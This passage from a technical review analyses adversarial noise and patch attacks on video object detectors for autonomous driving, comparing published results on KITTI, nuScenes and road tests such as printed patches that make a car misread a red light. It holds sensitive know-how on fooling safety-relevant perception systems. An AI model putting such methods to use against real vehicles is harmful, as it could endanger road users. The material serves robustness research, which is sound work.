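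Average precision barely differs between vanishing and fabrication attacks. On PASCAL VOC, per-input vanishing attacks lowered the mAP of one version of YOLOv3 from 83.43% to 0.31%, and fabrication attacks lowered it to 1.41%. Pavlitskaya and colleagues illustrate the misfire with an image and give no score for the first objective.

### Results without a defence

Pavlitskaya and colleagues attacked four detectors, a one-class and a two-class version for each dataset. The scores are AP for cars or mAP, in percent.

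| Detector | Score | No attack | ε = 5/255 | ε = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars only | AP | 74.82 | 34.73 | 2.08 |
| KITTI, cars and pedestrians | mAP | 50.93 | 34.49 | 4.43 |
| nuScenes, cars only | AP | 73.20 | 9.03 | 0.15 |
| nuScenes, cars and pedestrians | mAP | 27.55 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

With the larger budget, every detector loses more than 90% of its clean score. Four frames of history do not stop a white-box attacker who can change every pixel by 4% of the full range.

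The results are more mixed at the smaller budget, where the KITTI detectors keep 46% and 68% of their clean scores and the nuScenes detectors keep 12% and 3%. Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't explain the gap. It may be due to the amount of data used to compute each pattern, which was 26,030 sequences for nuScenes and 3,689 for KITTI. If the batch sizes were equal, 100 epochs gave the nuScenes pattern about seven times as many updates, and a longer attack on KITTI might have lowered its scores further. The nuScenes frames are also further apart in time, which could make earlier frames less useful for recovering a hidden car. The results in the table aren't enough to separate these explanations.

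Learning a second class doesn't have a consistent effect either. On KITTI, the two-class detector has an mAP of 34.49% at 5/255, so its APs for cars and pedestrians add up to 68.98%. Its pedestrian AP was 28.65% before the attack. Unless the noise improved this, its car AP is still at least 40.33%, which is higher than the car-only detector's 34.73%. On nuScenes, the two-class detector does worse on cars. Its mAP of 0.74% means that its car AP is at most 1.48%, compared with 9.03% for the car-only detector.

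The scores at 5/255 may also make the detectors look safer than they are. AP depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, and the confidence threshold is only 0.01. Suppose the noise cuts all confidences to a tenth. A car detected with a confidence of 0.9 drops to 0.09, which is still above the threshold, and the order of the boxes doesn't change. The AP stays almost the same, but a driving system that ignores boxes below 0.5 would miss every car. An attack that lowers confidences, as the empty-label attack does, could easily cause such failures.

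The experiment's other gaps matter less at the larger budget, where the detectors fail almost completely. Pavlitskaya and colleagues give one score per detector and budget, and don't report the spread over repeated attacks. They also don't test random noise of the same size. Some of the loss at 5/255 could in principle come from the detectors' sensitivity to noise in general, but random changes of 2% would have to be surprisingly harmful to explain much of a drop from 73% to 9%.

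To isolate the effect of history, one would attack a single-frame detector of the same design, and they did not do this. The nearest published figures come from *TOG*, which includes a universal vanishing attack on image detectors with a budget of about 8/255:

| Image detector | Test images | No attack (mAP) | Universal noise (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | PASCAL VOC | 83.43 | 14.16 |
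| YOLOv3, MobileNetV1 | PASCAL VOC | 72.51 | 20.44 |
| SSD300 | PASCAL VOC | 78.09 | 31.80 |
| SSD512 | PASCAL VOC | 79.83 | 46.17 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | MS COCO | 54.89 | 12.73 |

These detectors keep between 17% and 58% of their clean mAP. The temporal feature networks keep between 3% and 68% at 5/255 and less than 9% at 10/255, so they do not appear more robust. The comparison is rough because the classes, images and attack settings all differ. Driving footage may be an easier target for a single pattern than the varied photographs of PASCAL VOC, because a camera fixed to a car records the road at the bottom of every image and distant traffic in roughly the same rows of pixels.

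The patterns partly fit this idea. Pavlitskaya and colleagues amplified the pixel changes until they became visible and found a streak of colour at the horizon and wavelike shapes at the bottom. They also found structures resembling cars in the noise against one-class detectors, but not in the noise against two-class detectors. They interpret this as the attack mimicking the existing objects when these all belong to one class.

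A very simple detector shows how car shapes in the noise pattern might help to hide cars. Suppose it compares each part of the image with a template of a car and outputs how well they match. The small change that lowers this match most is the template with light and dark swapped, which still looks like a car. If the detector also has a template for pedestrians, the best pattern has to counteract both and may resemble neither. This explanation is speculative because the real network is much more complicated, and the evidence for car shapes comes from looking at a few images.

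### Structured noise for fixed cameras

Pavlitskaya and colleagues limit the size of every pixel change but not the shape of the pattern. Jacob and colleagues set no limit of this kind and instead penalise patterns that lack a simple structure. For a clip with frames *x*₁ to *x*_B and a detector *f*, they solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} L_{\text{total}}\big(f(x_b+\delta),\,f(x_b)\big)+\sum_{c}\Big(\lambda_1\|\delta^{c}\|_*+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\|\delta^{c}\|_F^2\Big)$$

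The first term rewards a large difference between the detector's outputs with and without the noise. The second sum runs over the colour channels *c*, where ‖δᶜ‖_F² is the sum of the squared pixel changes and ‖δᶜ‖_* is the nuclear norm, which measures structure.

One can write any grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one profile running down the image and one running across it. Vertical stripes need only one such pattern. The strengths of the patterns are called singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. If an attacker changes 100 pixels by 1 each, and no two of them share a row or column, the nuclear norm is 100. If the 100 pixels instead form a 10 × 10 square, it is 10. The ℓ₁ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, is 100 in both cases. Penalising the nuclear norm therefore favours the square over scattered dots, while penalising the ℓ₁ norm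 does not.

Jacob and colleagues take the idea from robust principal component analysis, which can split fixed-camera footage into a still background with a simple structure and a few moving objects. They show an ℓ₁ attack whose spots flicker, trail moving objects and spread over the street, while their own attack produces smoother patterns that lie mainly in the background. The choice of norm cannot explain all of this contrast. A pattern that is the same in every frame cannot flicker or follow a car under any norm, so the ℓ₁ noise they show evidently changes from frame to frame. The nuclear norm favours broad, regular patterns without referring to the background, but in fixed-camera footage most of the area these patterns cover is background.

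The loss used by Jacob and colleagues combines errors in the detected objects' outlines with a term for the confidences of all boxes above a threshold. They intend this term to make the detector less confident, but minimising the formula as printed raises the confidences unless the term's weight is negative. Here again, a wrong sign would turn a vanishing attack into a fabrication attack. The mistake is probably only in the notation, since their noise does remove boxes.

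The algorithm works directly on the singular values, which are the strengths of the patterns that make up the noise. In each of 100 iterations, it adjusts the patterns according to the gradient, then sets any strength of λ₁ or less to zero. A low-rank variant keeps only the strongest pattern in each colour channel.

Jacob and colleagues tested the attack on footage from three places:

- PETS 2009 has seven scenes of people walking, meeting and leaving objects behind, at seven frames per second.
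- EPFL-RLC comes from three cameras in a university building in Lausanne, at 60 frames per second.
- CW4C consists of 15 clips from a webcam above a road junction in Coldwater, Michigan.

Jacob and colleagues compared their method with two earlier attacks that also produce structured noise, adapting both to compute one perturbation for all frames of a clip. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (2024) stores the perturbation as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one, and applies gradient steps to both. For a 768 × 576 image with a rank of at most 58, about a tenth of the maximum, this takes about 78,000 numbers per colour channel instead of 442,000. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) builds up the perturbation while keeping its nuclear norm within a set limit. Its noise varies smoothly across the image, while ordinary PGD produces abrupt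 changes between neighbouring pixels.

The paper's main measure is the box ratio, the number of boxes detected with the noise divided by the number detected without it. A ratio of 0 means every box has disappeared. The table gives the average ratios for two of the datasets, followed by the nuclear norm of the noise.

| Attack | PETS 2009: box ratio | Nuclear norm | CW4C: box ratio | Nuclear norm |
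|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe | 1.04 | 36.5 | 0.82 | 39.4 |
| Low-rank PGD, 10% of full rank | 0.94 | 39.6 | 0.48 | 36.1 |
| Low-rank PGD, 50% | 0.67 | 60.9 | 0.41 | 65.2 |
| Low-rank PGD, 100% | 0.63 | 60.3 | 0.34 | 67.9 |
| Jacob and colleagues | 0.06 | 41.3 | 0.19 | 37.9 |
| Jacob and colleagues, low-rank variant | 0.45 | 17.7 | 0.42 | 14.3 |

On PETS 2009, the new attack removes 94% of the boxes, while Frank-Wolfe noise with a similar nuclear norm causes no net reduction. The low-rank variant beats every version of low-rank PGD on that dataset with less than half the nuclear norm. Jacob and colleagues report the lowest box ratio for their attack on EPFL-RLC as well.

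The size of the attack's advantage is less certain than its direction. The researchers chose λ₁ and λ₂ separately for each dataset and acknowledge that the attack is sensitive to both, while the rival attacks ran with the same limits throughout. The box ratio also counts boxes without checking whether they are correct, so missed people and false detections could offset each other and produce a ratio near 1.

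"Universal" has a narrower meaning here than in Pavlitskaya and colleagues' experiments on the temporal feature network, which use one pattern for hundreds of drives. Jacob and colleagues fit each pattern to the frames of one clip, all from a single viewpoint, and do not report testing it on other clips. A pattern that matches the background of a particular junction would not match the changing view from a moving car, and Jacob and colleagues name the fixed camera as a limitation.

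Their target, Mask R-CNN, also processes each frame separately. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) likewise attacked frame-by-frame detectors, with a new perturbation for every frame.

A recent attack on video segmentation also has to overcome information from earlier frames. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) targets SAM3, a network that outlines an object the user has chosen and follows it through a video. SAM3 permanently stores features of the first frame and compares later frames with them. The attack adds the same pattern to every frame, with a budget of 10/255.

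They found that even when the predicted outline in the first frame is blank, the values behind it can still contain traces of the object, which enter the memory and let SAM3 find the object again later. Their attack therefore targets the stored features. It makes those of the first frame resemble the features of a scene without the object, and it evens out the features that SAM3 computes when it reads from its memory.

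On the DAVIS17 videos, SAM3 scored 92.2 out of 100 without an attack when the user marked the object with an exact outline. The strongest earlier attack, which Shen and colleagues retrained for SAM3, lowered this to 55.4, and their own attack lowered it to 8.4. The earlier attack at least halved the score in 36% of the frames that SAM3 had tracked successfully, and the new one did so in 89%. The empty-label attack of Pavlitskaya and colleagues also acts only on the output, but the temporal feature network has no lasting memory from which to recover a missed car. It computes each prediction from only four images, all of which contain the noise in these experiments.

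## One patch for every sequence

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also computed one universal patch for each of the four undefended detectors. A patch replaces the pixels beneath it. Let *M* be a mask that equals 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere, and let *p* contain the patch's own pixel values. The detector then receives

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot p$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The values in *p* have no budget, but the attacker has far fewer of them to choose: 71 × 71 × 3 = 15,123, compared with about 1.4 million for noise on a KITTI image.

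Pavlitskaya and colleagues start the patch from random values and, as with the noise, optimize it for 100 epochs using Adam with unsigned gradients. The objective seems to differ, because the captions of their example images indicate that they kept gradient ascent on the detection loss for patches after abandoning it for noise. This objective rewards both missed objects and false detections.

The approach goes back to *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019), which showed that a patch can make the image detector YOLOv3 miss objects the patch doesn't touch. The earlier attack in *DPatch* lowered the loss for a false answer in which the patch itself was the object. Lee and Kolter suspect that this worked poorly because a detector can recognise the patch and still report everything else. Their attack instead raises the loss for the true boxes. When they restricted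 both attacks to valid pixel values, DPatch lowered the mAP from 55.4% to 39.6%, and their attack lowered it to 13.8%. Their patches covered 4% to 8% of the image and appeared at random positions.

A patch can affect distant objects because a detector's deeper layers combine information from large parts of the image. On nuScenes, the temporal feature network predicts boxes on a grid of 576 cells, each 32 × 32 pixels. A 71 × 71 patch overlaps 9 to 16 of them. It can hide a car in any other cell only through features that depend on both the patch's location and the car's.

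### Size and position

A 71 × 71 patch covers 5,041 pixels, or 1.1% of a 1224 × 370 KITTI image and 0.9% of a 1024 × 576 nuScenes image. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tried patches of 51 × 51 and 31 × 31 pixels, which have about half and a fifth of that area. The largest patch was the strongest, as they expected, and they used it in all further experiments. They give no scores for the smaller ones.

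They then tested 33 positions and found that the AP varied by only a few percentage points. This result is hard to interpret because they don't say whether they computed a new patch for each position. If they did, an attacker can choose almost any place in the image but must then keep the patch there. If they moved a finished patch around, the patch also works in positions it wasn't computed for.

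A second study from the same group makes it more likely that they computed new patches. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, attacked YOLOv3 with patches of 100 × 100 pixels in images of 416 × 416. They measured success as the share of objects that disappeared, compared with a plain white patch in the same place. A patch trained only at the centre of the image reached 95% there, but about 18% after a shift of even one pixel. A patch trained at a different random position in each image of a batch reached 73.5% across positions. The patch therefore had to be trained to tolerate movement, which made it less effective than the first patch was at the centre.

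### Results without a defence

The scores are AP for cars or mAP, in percent.

| Detector | Score | No attack | Universal patch | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars only | AP | 74.82 | 13.62 | 18% |
| KITTI, cars and pedestrians | mAP | 50.93 | 4.36 | 9% |
| nuScenes, cars only | AP | 73.20 | 6.20 | 8% |
| nuScenes, cars and pedestrians | mAP | 27.55 | 0.98 | 4% |

A patch covering about 1% of the image does more damage than noise of 5/255 on three of the four detectors, and only slightly less on the fourth. Four frames of history evidently don't stop the patch. As with noise, there is no single-frame detector of the same design to compare against, so we can't tell from the scores whether history helps a little.

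On KITTI, training the detector on pedestrians as well as cars didn't help it detect cars under attack. The two-class detector's APs for cars and pedestrians under attack add up to 8.72%, so its AP for cars can't exceed that, compared with 13.62% for the car-only detector.

The patches also made the detectors report objects that weren't there. On nuScenes, the detectors tended to find false cars inside the patch, while the two-class KITTI detector found false pedestrians. Pavlitskaya and colleagues suggest that this might be because the datasets contain different shares of pedestrians. They say that patches against the two-class nuScenes detector never imitated pedestrians because its training data contains too few of them. This is plausible for nuScenes, but elsewhere they also call pedestrians the underrepresented class on KITTI. If the attack imitated the more common class, it should have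 produced cars on both datasets. They don't report the class frequencies on KITTI or vary them in an experiment, so the explanation remains a guess.

False cars alone are unlikely to account for the low scores. Suppose every image shows four cars, the detector normally finds three of them without any errors, and the patch adds *k* false cars per image with the highest confidence. The AP then drops from 75% to 75% × 3/(3 + *k*). One false car per image lowers the AP to 56%, and 13 or 14 lower it to about 13.6%. Unless the detector fills the patch with false boxes, the patch must also hide many real cars. In one example from Pavlitskaya and colleagues, it suppresses all the original detections.

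AP can still exaggerate how many objects disappear. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a patch worn by a pedestrian often causes the detector to predict several poor boxes instead of one good one. None of them overlaps the true box by 50%, so the pedestrian counts as missed under AP, although a car would probably still brake. They propose a stricter measure, the share of images in which at least one pedestrian has no overlapping box. One of their patches, computed on YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv3, lowered the mAP to 16%, but a pedestrian disappeared entirely in only 50% of the images. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' patch usually lies away from the objects, so this effect may be smaller in their experiments.

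### A patch on every object

Xie and colleagues tested a different kind of universal patch on nuScenes. They put a copy on every object, so an attacker would have to attach one to every car and pedestrian. Each copy was centred on the object's 3D box as the camera sees it and scaled to 0.3 times the object's apparent size, so it moves with the object and grows as the object comes closer.

The training objective makes the detector confuse classes. Each object *i* has a true label *l*ᵢ and a false label *l*′ᵢ, which is "pedestrian" for cars and "car" for everything else. With *f* for the detector's confidence in a label, the attack seeks

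$$\max_{p}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f^{\,l'_i}(x+p,\,i)-f^{\,l_i}(x+p,\,i)\Big]$$

where *x* + *p* stands for the image with the patches in place. The paper says that the attack minimises this difference, but that would strengthen the correct labels.

Any patch in the middle of an object hides part of it, so Xie and colleagues used a random pattern of the same size as a control. They computed patches on seven detectors and tested each patch on all seven. The table gives the mAP in percent for four of the detectors. FCOS3D finds 3D boxes in single images, and PETR combines images from several cameras without estimating distances explicitly.

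| Patch computed on | BEVFormer | BEVDepth | PETR | FCOS3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 28.16 | 23.80 | 25.15 | 23.79 |
| BEVFormer | 26.63 | 21.32 | 23.01 | 20.98 |
| BEVDepth | 26.93 | 22.13 | 24.22 | 22.75 |
| PETR | 25.61 | 18.95 | 12.36 | 18.25 |
| FCOS3D | 22.05 | 14.10 | 6.83 | 7.24 |

The patch computed on FCOS3D transfers well, lowering PETR's mAP by 73% relative to the random pattern without using PETR's weights. Xie and colleagues conclude that patches from some BEV detectors transfer poorly, but the patches computed on BEVFormer and BEVDepth hardly work even against the detectors they were computed on. BEVFormer's mAP falls by 5% under its own patch and by 22% under the one from FCOS3D. An attacker with BEVFormer's weights could have used the FCOS3D patch, so the optimisation on BEVFormer clearly missed a much better solution. BEVFormer's small loss under its own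 patch is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

Xie and colleagues also took a patch computed on nuScenes with another single-image detector and tested it on KITTI. The score for easy objects fell from 64.4 to 44.2, but a random pattern, used as a control, already lowered it to 53.6. More than half of the loss therefore came from covering part of the object. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report no such control, though a patch over 1% of the image can't cover much of the traffic.

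The main results list an mAP of 26.03% under universal patches for BEVFormer with memory of earlier frames, but this number almost certainly belongs to the version without memory. According to the appendix, the universal-patch experiment used BEVFormer without temporal information, and 26.03 is exactly the mean of the eight BEVFormer scores in the full transfer results, including the one for the random pattern. The experiment therefore gives no usable evidence on whether memory protects against a universal patch. Other experiments by Xie and colleagues test detectors with memory, but with perturbations computed for particular images.

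### From the image to the street

Pavlitskaya and colleagues write that someone could print their patch and use it in the real world, but they did not print it. As far as the paper indicates, the patch covers the same pixels in all four frames, like a mark on the lens. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) built a physical attack of this kind by sticking a partly transparent pattern onto a camera lens. The sticker kept the detector from finding 42% of stop signs, while the detector still found nearly 80% of the other objects. The attacker needs access to the car's camera, and a translucent sticker can't set pixels to arbitrary values.

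A patch in the street changes position and size in the image from frame to frame. If a car drives at 50 km/h towards a sign one metre wide and records four frames 500 milliseconds apart, the sign could be 31 metres away in the first frame and 10 metres away in the last. A camera with a 70° field of view and 1,024 pixels across would show it 24, 31, 43 and 73 pixels wide. At ten frames per second, with the same final distance, the widths would be 52, 57, 64 and 73 pixels. Only at 73 pixels is the sign roughly the size of the patch that Pavlitskaya and colleagues used, and at 24 pixels it is smaller than the smallest they tried. Their results don't show how a patch would perform under these conditions. An attacker could include the movement in the training, as *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) does with rendered 3D objects.

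Printing also changes the patch. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) applied patches to five objects, first digitally and then as stickers from an industrial printer. The detectors' mean confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the digital patch and 0.90 with the printed one, so printing removed about three quarters of the effect. The camera recorded different values for 99% of the patch's pixels, by as much as 242 on the 0–255 scale. Even two photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78% of their pixels on average.

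Attackers can prepare for this by varying the patch during training. In *Suppress with a Patch*, the first printed patches made no object vanish. After retraining with random changes of colour, brightness, contrast, rotation and size, the patches reached an average success rate of 56.1%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports better results, with high success rates after printing and in real scenes. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), Yan, Hu and colleagues report the same for patches that people wear, but at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, which have little relevance to a moving car. By contrast, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports a drone test of patches meant to create false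 detections and suppress neighbouring objects, and found no frame in which the patches worked as intended.

Printing can reverse which placement works best. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared a patch on a car's roof with strips on the ground around it. In digital images, the strips were stronger, lowering the detector's confidence by 86% on average, against 73% for the roof patch. After printing, the roof patch lowered confidence by 66% to 80% in a side street, and the strips lowered it by 57% and 25% in the two conditions tested. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' patch, like the strips, acts on objects from outside, so its digital scores may be a particularly poor guide to its strength in print.

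The effect of distance depends on the target. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) finds that a detector's AP recovers from 60% to 85% as the distance to a printed patch grows from 0 to 9 metres. Cao and colleagues filmed a pedestrian with an A4 patch from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. One image detector missed the pedestrian for 2.3 seconds without a break, compared with 0.17 to 0.40 seconds for patches from three earlier attacks. The 2.3-second gap fell within roughly the last four metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.3 seconds and would have to brake much earlier.

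In the most relevant road test, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025, *Fool the Stoplight*) put printed patches under traffic lights to make a self-driving Audi mistake red for green. The car used ATLAS, a system that runs image detectors on two camera streams and then combines their results with a map and information from earlier frames. This is not temporal fusion, because the combination happens after detection, but they found that a patch still had to produce the same wrong label consistently over several frames to work.

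At medium distances, the largest patch, 80 centimetres wide, made the car drive towards a red light without slowing. Below 7 metres, ATLAS sometimes recovered the correct colour, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Below 2 metres, it always recognised the red light, but by then the car stopped beyond the stop line. The patch barely lowered the system's confidence under a clear, bright sky and worked only some of the time under clouds. Where several traffic lights applied to the car, attacking one of them did not change its decision. Pavlitska and colleagues give no success rates for these drives, and they don't separate the contribution of earlier frames from that of the map and the second camera stream.

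## Which frames an attacker must change, and whether a longer history protects

Noise in all four frames leaves the car-only KITTI detector with almost no correct detections at the larger budget. Pavlitskaya and colleagues used the same detector to test how much of the sequence an attacker needs to change. They kept the budget at 10/255 and added noise to only some of the frames. They tested each choice of frames twice, first with the noise they had computed for the whole sequence and then with new noise computed for exactly those frames.

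There are 15 ways to attack one or more of four frames, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested nine. The table below sorts these nine attacks by strength and gives the AP for cars in percent.

| Attack | Noise reused from the whole sequence | Noise computed for the chosen frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.82 | 74.82 |
| Weakest choice of frames | 70.68 | 58.46 |
| Second weakest | 67.02 | 45.43 |
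| Third | 53.14 | 36.21 |
| Fourth | 50.84 | 22.14 |
| Fifth | 32.45 | 10.13 |
| Sixth | 23.91 | 5.77 |
| Seventh | 6.19 | 2.96 |
| Eighth | 3.80 | 2.74 |
| All four frames | 2.08 | 2.08 |

According to the paper's text, a single perturbed frame does more damage the later it comes in the sequence, and changing only the oldest frame does the least. The attack works best on the frames immediately before the current one and gets stronger as the attacker changes more of the history. Changing only the current frame is significantly weaker.

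If later frames do more damage when attacked one at a time, the current frame must be the most damaging single frame. The paper's statements are then consistent only if an attack on the current frame alone is weak compared with attacks that also change earlier frames. Its conclusion that the immediately preceding frames have a greater impact would likewise have to mean greater than that of older frames, not of the current one.

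The eight partial attacks rank in the same order with both kinds of noise. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report one score per attack, so this agreement is useful evidence that the order comes from the network and not from chance in computing the noise. The order of the strongest attacks is less certain because their scores with newly computed noise are within a point of each other.

The effect of a partial attack depends on which portion of the input is changed, although the paper's abstract states that attacking even a portion is enough to fool the network. With newly computed noise, five of the eight partial attacks leave less than a third of the clean score, but the weakest leaves 78% of it. Those five also do more damage than noise of 5/255 in all four frames, which left an AP of 34.73%. An attacker who can reach only part of the sequence can therefore sometimes compensate with a larger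 budget.

Computing one noise pattern for the full sequence and then removing it from some frames makes the detector look much safer than it is. For the fourth choice of frames, the detector keeps 68% of its clean score under this reused noise, but 30% under newly computed noise.

### Why recent frames have more influence

A much simplified detector helps to explain the results. Suppose its confidence in a car is a weighted sum of all pixel values in the four frames, and *w*ₖ contains the weights for frame *k*. If *A* is the set of attacked frames, noise within the budget can lower the confidence by at most

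$$\epsilon\sum_{k\in A}\|w_k\|_1$$

where ‖*w*ₖ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights for frame *k*. Each attacked frame adds its own share of the damage, and frames with larger weights add more.

If this detector simply averages the four frames, a noise pattern added to one frame has a quarter of the effect it would have on a single-frame detector. The same pattern added to all four frames has the same effect as on a single-frame detector. Averaging halves random noise that differs from frame to frame, because the random changes partly cancel.

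Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that attacking all four frames did more damage than attacking one. If the four frames share one noise mask, as the paper's wording suggests, the temporal feature network evidently doesn't rely mainly on subtracting an earlier frame from the current one to detect movement. Subtraction would cancel a pattern that appears in both frames, so attacking all four would do less damage than attacking one.

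The simplified detector also shows why reused noise can be weaker. The best pattern for one frame depends only on that frame's weights, but the best shared pattern depends on the sum of all four frames' weights. Where a pixel's weight in one frame has the opposite sign to the sum, the reused noise pushes that pixel in the wrong direction. The real network is not a weighted sum, so the best noise for one frame also depends on what the other frames contain.

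The temporal feature network probably learns larger weights for recent frames, although its design does not explicitly favour them. All four images pass through stems with the same weights, and late fusion keeps the four time steps separate through much of the network. But training rewards only correct boxes in the last frame, and a moving car is closer to its last-frame position in recent images than in earlier ones.

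The 3D filters may add to the influence of the frame just before the current one. Each filter covers three neighbouring time steps, with filler values at the ends of the sequence. In one layer, the first and last frames therefore each reach two time steps of the output, while the two middle frames each reach three. Through two layers, an outer frame has 5 routes to the output and a middle frame has 8. Through three layers, the counts are 13 and 21. If all weights were equal, a middle frame would have about 1.6 times the influence of an outer one. The trained weights are not equal, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't report them, so this is only a possible contribution.

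One could test such explanations by looking at the weights, as Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, did for networks that recognise human actions. They perturbed one frame at a time and found that the most vulnerable frames followed from each network's structure:

- In I3D, every fourth frame was much more vulnerable than the rest. The first layer combines five frames at a time, and its average weight for the fifth was 0.10, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the others. The first two layers also move forward in steps that leave eight time steps out of 32, so only some frames ever come under the large weight.
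- SlowFast has one branch that receives all 32 frames and another that receives every fourth. The vulnerable frames were exactly the eight that both branches receive.
- ir-CSN has no such steps in its first layers, and its vulnerability was fairly even. It rose somewhat towards both ends of the clip, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to the filler values there.

The rise in ir-CSN goes against the route count above, which suggests that the ends should matter less. Filler values can evidently increase or decrease the influence of the ends, and the temporal feature network would need to be measured separately.

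Hwang and colleagues changed the predicted action in at least 91% of clips for all three action networks by adding noise to a single frame. They computed the noise for each clip, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. A universal pattern in one frame needed a far larger budget. At 32, a pattern computed from 1,500 videos changed the prediction in more than 80% of new clips for every network. A budget of 32 is more than three times the budget in the KITTI experiment, so the two sets of results don't show which kind of network is more fragile.

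Hwang and colleagues also found that, for I3D and SlowFast, a universal pattern computed from several vulnerable frames worked better than one computed from the most vulnerable frame alone. This seems to conflict with the advantage of noise made for particular frames. However, Hwang and colleagues had far fewer clips than Pavlitskaya and colleagues had sequences, so the additional frames may have acted as extra training data. The vulnerable frames in I3D and SlowFast also play nearly the same role, unlike the four frames of the temporal feature network.

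### What clean history is worth on a moving car

With newly computed noise, all nine attacks lowered the KITTI detector's score by at least 16 points, including one that changed only the oldest frame. The trained network's output therefore depends on its earlier frames. On clean video, though, earlier frames added about three points at most in the matched comparison by Weber and colleagues. Adversarial noise can push features to values they never reach on ordinary roads, so altering a frame that contributes little to detection can still do a lot of harm.

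Clean history seems to weaken an attack on the current frame. Xie and colleagues also found that clean past frames weaken a per-input attack on a BEV detector, while attacked past frames can make its effect worse. But on a running camera, each current frame becomes part of the history for the next prediction. If malware starts adding noise to the video, the first prediction uses one attacked frame and three clean ones. The second uses two of each, and from the fourth onwards all four frames contain the noise. At KITTI's ten frames per second, the last clean frame leaves the sequence 0.3 seconds after the first attacked frame arrives.

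The same process helps the attacker when the attack stops. A single perturbed image is an input to four successive predictions, first as the current frame and finally as the oldest, whereas a single-frame detector would recover with the next image.

An attacker might also perturb only some of the frames, perhaps to make the noise harder to see. In a test by Hwang and colleagues, 15 viewers hardly ever noticed a single perturbed frame in a video, although they often noticed strong noise when they saw the frame as a still image. If an attacker added noise to every fourth image, each prediction by the temporal feature network would use exactly one attacked frame. That frame's position in the input would change from one prediction to the next, so strong and weak attacks would alternate. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested separate sequences, not continuous video, so it is unknown how long such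 an attack would keep a car hidden.

### Two, three and four frames on nuScenes

The partial attacks all use a four-frame detector. To test whether sequence length itself affects robustness, Pavlitskaya and colleagues also trained car-only detectors on nuScenes with three and two frames. AP on clean images was 73.20% with four frames, 63.12% with three and 52.18% with two. They conclude that a longer history improves adversarial robustness as well as clean accuracy.

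The paper gives no scores under attack for the two detectors that use fewer frames, and it doesn't state which attack or budget was used on them. The only evidence is one sentence saying that the attack strength "also decreases correspondingly" as the number of frames falls. Taken literally, this contradicts the conclusion, because a weaker attack would mean that a detector using fewer frames is more robust. The intended meaning may be that the AP under attack decreases, which would fit the conclusion better.

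If "attack strength" means the number of points lost, it had to decrease as the detector used fewer frames. The four-frame detector loses 64 points to noise of 5/255, 67 to the patch and 73 to noise of 10/255. The three-frame detector has only 63 points to lose and the two-frame detector has 52, so neither could lose as many.

If the sentence refers to AP under attack, the shorter detectors could score lower only because their clean AP is lower. At 5/255, the four-frame detector keeps 12.3% of its clean AP, which leaves 9.0%. If the shorter detectors kept the same share, their APs would be 7.8% and 6.4%. AP would then fall with each frame removed, even though every detector lost the same proportion of its clean AP. A comparison at 10/255 would be nearly meaningless, because the four-frame detector's AP is only 0.15% and AP can't fall below zero.

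Clean accuracy is a poor substitute for the missing scores. *VCR-Bench* (2026) tested video classifiers and found that the network with the highest clean accuracy was still highly vulnerable, while some older, less accurate networks were more robust. Robustness appeared to depend more on how a network combines evidence across frames than on its clean accuracy.

The clean scores raise a doubt about the comparison, because the shorter detectors may be worse for reasons other than having less history. If each frame adds ten points, a single-frame detector should reach only about 42%, yet the single-frame networks of Weber and colleagues came within about three points of their four-frame counterparts on KITTI. History could help more on nuScenes, where the frames are further apart and the scenes more varied. But in late fusion, the number and position of the fusion blocks also depend on the sequence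 length, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't describe the shorter networks or give their parameter counts. Removing a frame also shortens the time the input covers, from 1.5 seconds to 1.0 and then 0.5, so the experiment changes both the number of frames and the time span even if the networks are otherwise equal.

### The missing single-frame detector

Attacking a single-frame detector with nearly the same design would test the claim directly. Weber and colleagues had already built such a detector for the Inception design, which Pavlitskaya and colleagues also use. The two versions score so similarly without an attack that a large difference under attack would be easy to interpret.

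KITTI with noise of 5/255 would be a good setting for comparing the four-frame detector with a single-frame one, because the four-frame detector keeps 46% of its clean score there and could turn out either more or less robust. Suppose the single-frame detector had a clean AP of 72%. If noise computed for it lowered its AP to 15%, history would have protected the four-frame detector. A drop to about 33%, which is 46% of 72%, would mean that history made no difference, and a drop to only 50% would mean that history made the four-frame detector more vulnerable. The last outcome is quite possible, since an attacker who can compute a different pattern for each frame has four times as many values to choose.

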